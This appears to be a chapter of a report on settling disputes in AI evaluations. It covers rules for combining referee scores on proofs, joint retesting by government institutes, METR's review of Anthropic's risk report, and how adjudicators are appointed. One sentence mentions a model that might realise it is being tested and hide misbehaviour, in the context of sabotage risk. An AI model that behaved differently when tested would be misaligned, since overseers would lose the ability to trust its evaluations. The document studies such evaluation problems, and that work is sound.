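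A human reviewer and an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, independently rated each anonymised piece of work from 1 to 7 and gave reasons. If the two ratings were the same, that rating was final. If they differed, even by a single point, a second human expert read the evidence and both assessments, explained her or his view and set the final rating. With *h* for the first human's rating, *m* for the model's and *z* for the second human's, the final rating *q* is

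q = h if h = m, and q = z if h ≠ m

The second expert doesn't have to choose between the two ratings or stay within their range. If the first human gives 4 and the AI reviewer gives 6, the final rating could be 3. The AI reviewer can therefore trigger a second opinion but can't overrule a human by itself, which is sensible for a reviewer that is cheap to run but makes odd mistakes.

The rule saves experts' time, which is one of the reasons Wang and colleagues give for it. But when the first human and the model make the same mistake, no second expert looks at the work. When a second expert is consulted, they see both earlier ratings before giving their own, and may be reluctant to depart far from them. Another weakness is that ProofLoom's developers also ran the comparison it won. Two Lean experts wrote the marking criteria together, and the reviewers weren't told which system had produced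 which work, but the reviewers could have recognised a system by its style.

### Three referees and one proof

Suppose three referees score a proof 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the pass mark is 0.5. Whether the proof passes depends on how the organisers combine the scores.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.33 | Fail |
| Minimum | −0.5 | Fail |
| Median | 0.5 | Pass |
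| Majority | Two of three at or above 0.5 | Pass |

All four rules are reasonable, so an organiser who chooses one after seeing the scores can also choose the verdict. The organisers have to choose the rule before any referee reads the proof, or at least before anyone who knows which system wrote the proof sees the scores.

The mean uses every score but gives an extreme referee extra influence. If the harshest referee had given 0 instead of −0.5, the mean would have been exactly 0.5 and the proof would have passed. A referee who wants a system to fail can therefore change the result by exaggerating. With the median, it makes no difference whether the lowest score is 0 or −0.5. The minimum gives every referee a veto, which suits a claim that would do great harm if it were wrong, but it also lets one careless referee cause a sound proof to fail.

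Moshkov and colleagues measured this trade-off with AI judges. They collected 16 judgements on each of 300 proofs, eight from each of two versions of their model, and compared several rules for accepting a proof. They counted a proof as correct if the separate jury gave it full marks.

| Judgements needed to accept a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
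| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

They chose unanimity because their system would stop searching once it accepted a proof, but could return to one it had wrongly rejected. Graders in an evaluation usually don't return to a proof they have rejected, so if they reject a sound one, the system gets no credit for it. A rule that works well inside an AI system can therefore be far too strict for measuring what the system can do.

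None of these rules depends on why the third referee gave −0.5. If she found a false step that can't be repaired, the proof fails, even if two colleagues liked it. If she only disliked the writing, it should probably pass. Under a better rule for proofs, the organisers would send any claim of a fatal error to the other two referees, ask whether they can answer it, and use the median only if the dispute remains. They can set that procedure in advance as well.

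### New tests that both sides accept

When evaluators disagree about elicitation, they need to rerun a test, which government institutes can do together. Suppose one institute finds that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, while another finds 55%. They first confirm that they tested the same version of the model. The first institute then repeats the test with the second's software. If its result rises to 53%, elicitation explains nearly all of the gap. If it stays near 30%, each institute can grade the other's recorded runs to see whether they grade differently.

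This works only if both institutes can run the model. An institute that only contributes tasks and translations, as Kenya's apparently did in 2025, can object to a result but can't rerun the test. Joint reports can also hide disagreement, because governments may prefer to publish one agreed conclusion. Both institutes should therefore record their own results before discussing a common one.

Opponents can also design a test together, a practice the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as "adversarial collaboration". Before the test, they agree on the tasks, the budget, the graders and which results would count against each side. Suppose a developer expects its model to succeed at 60% of some new tasks, while a critic expects 10%. They could agree that four or more successes in ten independent tasks will favour the developer and fewer will favour the critic. The test would then favour the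 developer about 95% of the time if the developer is right, and the critic about 99% of the time if the critic is right.

Ten tasks are enough only because the two predictions are far apart. If the developer expected 40% and the critic 30%, they would need roughly 240 tasks to identify the right prediction 95% of the time, whichever it was. Calculating the number of tasks beforehand may show them that they hardly disagree, or that no practical test could settle the matter. The procedure also requires both sides to make a definite prediction. A critic who says only that the model doesn't "really" understand biology has not said what result would change her mind.

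### Anthropic, METR and a survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold.

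In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer employees could choose was that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold within three months, with a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who had first given other answers, but not with those who had already given the reassuring one. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

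Anthropic told METR during the review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, a possibility the report's argument did not address.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had asked whether the model was dangerous, while METR also asked whether the report proved that it wasn't. Another AI expert could not have made the survey more informative. METR recommended a new one with more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities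 below 1%.

Anthropic had a right of reply throughout. According to METR's updated review, METR sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the review on 27 April. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, including to the description of the missing answer. METR published both and advised readers to rely on the original. This was a good way to handle a reply, because Anthropic could correct its report without erasing the record of what METR had found. METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It accepted that report's overall conclusion but questioned whether Anthropic's tests could detect misbehaviour in a model that might realise it was being tested.

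METR published the last assessment in these reviews, but only because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review or redacted sensitive information from it, but did neither. No third party ruled on the dispute, and the model was already on sale. Anthropic also decided what to change in its own report.

METR had more freedom in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February and March 2026. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this lets a developer protect its secrets but not hide that a verdict depends on them.

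### Who appoints the adjudicator

A developer that can't choose the evaluator may still influence the outcome by choosing who settles disputes. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, for example, keeps the final ruling on redactions within OpenAI and its foundation. Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that could request an outside review of the company's August risk report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report. Such a power has little effect if nobody uses it, so the rules should specify what triggers a review, such as a disagreement about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

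Appointing adjudicators before a dispute arises would be safer. A body independent of both sides could keep a panel for each subject and draw from it by lot, as in the proposals for choosing evaluators. Either side could object to an adjudicator only for a documented conflict of interest. In a small field, nearly every specialist may have worked with one of the sides. The best available choice may then be two adjudicators with opposite ties and a neutral chair who understands evidence but not necessarily the subject.

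Rules set in advance limit even a badly chosen adjudicator. If the organisers have already fixed the pass mark, the way to combine scores and the evidence each side may submit, the adjudicator can't change them to suit one system. No set of rules will cover every case, so when an unexpected one arises, the adjudicator should write the new rule before learning which system it will help.

Published reports let outsiders check how the adjudicator used the remaining discretion. Outsiders can also use a dissenting opinion to judge how secure the verdict is. Suppose three referees are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a proof had an even chance of being correct beforehand. If all three pass it, the probability that it is correct is about 98%. If two pass it and one fails it, the probability is only 80%. Publishing only "pass" would hide that difference and the dissenter's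 reason, which a later specialist might find convincing.

Some reports can't be published in full, such as those that explain how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. The adjudicator can still publish the vote, the rule and as much of each side's reasoning as is safe. It can also give the complete file to a second body with the power to reopen the case. The dissenter should be able to ask that body for a review, because the majority has little reason to do so.
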